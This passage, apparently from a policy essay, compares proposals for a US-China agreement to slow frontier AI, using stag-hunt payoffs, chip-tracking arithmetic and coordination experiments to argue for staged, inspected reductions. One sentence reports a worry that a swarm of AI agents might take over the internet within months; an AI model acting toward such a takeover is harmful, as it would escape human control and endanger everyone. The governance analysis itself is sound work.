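*AI 2040*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed scenario for a deal between Washington and Beijing. It recommends "Plan A", in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while AI development continues. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a verified ban on runaway self-improvement in a world where the economy still roughly doubles every year. Both countries scale up quickly in the early 2030s, pause mid-decade once models match human geniuses, and deploy them widely after more safety research.

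The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter, although it would leave current, safe applications available.

"Coordinated Pausing" (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an earlier scheme for companies, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the others pause too once notified. They resume when they have adequate precautions. The scheme could rest on voluntary promises, contracts, a shared auditor, or law.

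Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the view that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual slowdown.

The fifth is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which twelve Chinese and Western researchers wrote for the Safe AI Forum. It examines how the US and China could turn broad goals into checkable claims, and sets out three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

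A dash in the table means that the proposal's summary doesn't specify that feature, though the full text may. The first and last rows are inferences from the proposals' designs.

| | Plan A | Draft treaty | Coordinated pausing | Throttling for pacing | US-China verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose defection would undo it | United States or China | United States or China, perhaps others with enough chips | Any leading developer | United States or China | United States or China |
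| Detection | 98.5% of chips tracked, after 1–2 years of preparation; speed – | Good at declared sites, poor at small hidden ones; speed – | Capability tests, as fast as developers report them | – | Three approaches, some less mature than others; speed – |
| Who sees the findings | Both governments; public – | – | Other developers; public – | – | – |
| Start | – | – | One pauses, the rest follow | Threat first, then a mutual deal | No start proposed |
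| Entry threshold | Both countries | – | None if voluntary | Both countries | None proposed |
| Staged growth | Growth, then a pause, then wide use | Staged build-up | Could move from promises to law | – | Research and testing first |
| Loss from restraining alone | Moderate, since both keep building | Large, since the American lead is short | Whatever rivals gain during the pause | Smaller for the United States if China is slower | Depends on the deal |

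Coordinated pausing is the only one of the five proposals that clearly settles who stops first. The company whose model fails the test stops first, and this will often be the leader, which is best placed to wait a few weeks for the others. That would avoid the contest over who goes second in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a company can avoid going first by testing less thoroughly, so someone else has to run or watch the tests.

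The two treaty designs differ most in how much computing power they would leave unmonitored. The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives 98.5% as the share of chips tracked. In a world with 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000 chips. A tenth of those, or 30,000, could perform the 10<sup>24</sup> operations of the draft treaty's training limit in about a day if they worked together at 40% of full speed. Satellites should notice 30,000 such chips at one site but might miss them if they were split among four. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave outside monitored facilities would need about five years to perform the same number of operations.

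Plan A can tolerate more leakage because the honest side keeps nearly all of its computing power running and could answer a secret project with a far larger one. This protection is weakest during the planned pause, when both sides would have most to fear. Each government would then hold models as capable as human geniuses and could set them to research overnight, so the other might have very little time to respond.

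The draft treaty faces a related problem, because AI has advanced since Scher and colleagues wrote it. A government that stopped all large training runs today would still have models that can do much of the work of AI research. The treaty therefore has to rely more on its ban on dangerous research than on its cap on training, and research is much harder for inspectors to detect than chips.

Every design that relies on new technology has a timing problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify limits on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In September, Amodei worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. An agreement that starts soon would have to rely on human inspectors at first and improve its instruments later.

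### What a threat of throttling would do

To put Goldstein and Salib's premise in the payoffs used so far, suppose that joint restraint is worth 4 to the United States but only 2.5 to China, because the deal freezes China in second place. Racing alone is worth 3 to China, so it would race even if reassurance made it certain that the United States would restrain itself.

If the United States slows China's programme whenever China races, China's payoff from racing falls by 1, whether or not the United States also races. Racing alone is then worth 2 to China and joint racing 1. China now has a reason to restrain, but only if it is at least 67% sure that the United States will too. If the deal also gave China equal standing, so that joint restraint was worth 4 to it as well, that threshold would fall to 33%. In this example, the threat gives China a reason to join the agreement, and fair terms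 do at least as much as the threat to keep it in.

Throttling also changes American incentives. If it made an open race worth 2.5 to the United States instead of 2, the confidence the country would need before pausing would rise from 67% to 71%. If throttling also held China back enough to make pausing alone worth 1 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to 60%.

A threat works only if compliance removes it. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports three bills that Amodei has asked Congress to pass to tighten those controls. If the United States meant to keep tightening them whatever China did, China would get nothing in return for restraint. American officials might reply that the controls protect the United States against a breakout. That is true, and an offer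 to lift them would be believable because the United States would have to give up that protection.

### A two-party agreement in small steps

No proposal in the table specifies all the features that the experiments and models support. In a design that combined them, the United States and China might each divide their AI computing power into tenths. The United States would move its first tenth into halls that both sides inspect, where the chips would do no training. Inspectors would confirm this to both governments at once. China would then have two weeks to match the move, and would go first in the next round. After ten monthly rounds, all declared chips would be under the limit.

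Parties need less trust to take the first step if they move in turn. With the original stag hunt payoffs, if both must stop on the same day, each needs to be 67% sure that the other will stop. If one stops completely and the other follows after checking, the first needs to be only 50% sure, because it can no longer get 3 by racing alone. If it keeps racing, the other does too, and it gets 2. If they stop in ten equal steps, the party in front is never more than one step ahead. It risks 0.2 to gain 2, so it needs to be only 9% sure that the other will follow to the end. With five steps, it needs to be 17% sure.

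This assumes that the losses are equal at each step, that a party left alone can return to where it was, and that the other side's steps are real. Small steps protect a government from a partner that refuses to follow, but not from one that matches every visible step while racing at a hidden site. If the United States saw a 10% chance of hidden racing, and expected to lose the full 2 if it happened, its required confidence would rise from 9% to 17%.

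The evidence for moving in small steps is moderate. In Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment, the groups that could watch everyone lost nothing when their attempts failed, and experiments on gradual commitment also support small steps. But this approach adds ten months of danger, and both sides would still train large models for most of that time. Growth in the number of chips could also cancel out the steps. If each country's stock doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, and the tenths referred to the initial stock, both would finish with more than twice as many active chips as they started with. The limit therefore has to apply to new chips as well.

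The evidence better supports starting with two parties. Pairs outperform larger groups in nearly every experiment, and large investors in mutual funds behaved more calmly when surrounded by other large investors. But two governments count as two parties only if each can bind its own companies. The American side includes at least four competing developers, and the September accord gives Washington no power to stop any of them. Amodei's proposed legislation would come closer to binding them, since it would let government testers or licensed third parties block both the training and the release of a model. The two governments would also have to keep chips away from everyone else, which would give excluded countries a reason to build their own.

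The case for sharing findings rests mainly on theory and a few experiments on public announcements. Sharing also requires giving up some secrecy, and a second Lawfare article describes a partial remedy from cryptography. One side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other side receives the result with proof that the right program ran on the right data. Inspectors could then certify that a data centre had done no forbidden training without revealing its other work. The method does not cover undeclared data centres, and Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms they discuss differ in maturity and need more research and testing. Both governments would also receive bad news at the same time, so they should agree beforehand how long to investigate a suspicious reading before either may respond.

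The last feature is a restart that both sides have prepared. This limits what a party loses if it alone shows restraint. New START's limits survived without inspections, which suggests that such a reserve can stabilize an agreement. But working chips and trained staff also help a government that decides to cheat, so preparation helps as long as it speeds up the response by more than it speeds up the violation. Suppose a breakout takes 12 months and the other side needs 3 months to restart, which leaves inspectors 9 months to detect the breakout. If better preparation shortened the restart to 1 month and the breakout to 11, inspectors would have 10 months. If it shortened the breakout to 9 instead, they would have only 8.

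Keeping the reserve in the jointly inspected halls is one way to get the first effect without too much of the second. A government could switch its reserve on quickly but not secretly, because the inspectors would see it at once, and the other side could then switch on its own. A secret programme would have to use other chips and other people. The parties would have to accept that either could end the agreement in a day, and both would know this during every crisis.

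### From students to governments

If governments behaved like the students in the experiments, this design would have fair odds even without its safeguards. In the games with a required confidence of 67 to 69% that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, 73 to 90% of players cooperated in the first round. At those rates, two governments would both restrain in 53 to 81% of cases. These figures are not a reliable forecast, because the students risked only small sums and nearly always had the same payoffs as their partners. They were also shown those payoffs, so they had no reason to dispute them.

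Disputed risks are probably the most serious difference. A student who wonders whether his partner will cooperate at least knows what the partner stands to gain, but a government has to guess how dangerous the other side believes AI to be, and may itself be wrong about the danger. In most of the models that include this kind of doubt, it makes restraint harder. Unequal stakes create a different problem. The agreement has to satisfy whichever party needs more confidence, and in Gan's example that is increasingly the party that is behind.

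Other differences favour governments. They can talk for years, employ specialists to study each other, inspect sites, and write down in advance what each will do if something goes wrong. They also usually decide as teams, which did better than individuals in the laboratory. Experience may help as well. In "Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?" (2006), David Cooper had working managers and undergraduates try to rescue the same kind of failing firm he studied with Brandts. The managers got their employees to coordinate sooner, largely because of how they communicated with them, but the undergraduates also succeeded. This supports using students to learn the direction of an effect, but is a reason to be careful about its size.

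The comparisons that seem safest to apply to AI are therefore those that appear in several games, have a plain explanation and show up outside the laboratory. The findings that coordination is easier when a party loses less by restraining alone and when fewer parties are indispensable both meet these conditions. There is much less evidence that it helps to see every member rather than two neighbours, or to add new members slowly, advice that comes mainly from 12 sessions in one study.

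Much of this evidence is weaker if governments have only one chance. Weber's groups, Devetag's precedents and the students who returned to 7 in the fourth round all depended on trying again after a failure. If the first secret breakout decides everything, only the first-round results apply, and those vary widely even between games that require the same confidence. Under a ten-step agreement, the parties could survive a failure in several early rounds, but not in the last few, when most of the chips would already be idle and a hidden programme would matter most.
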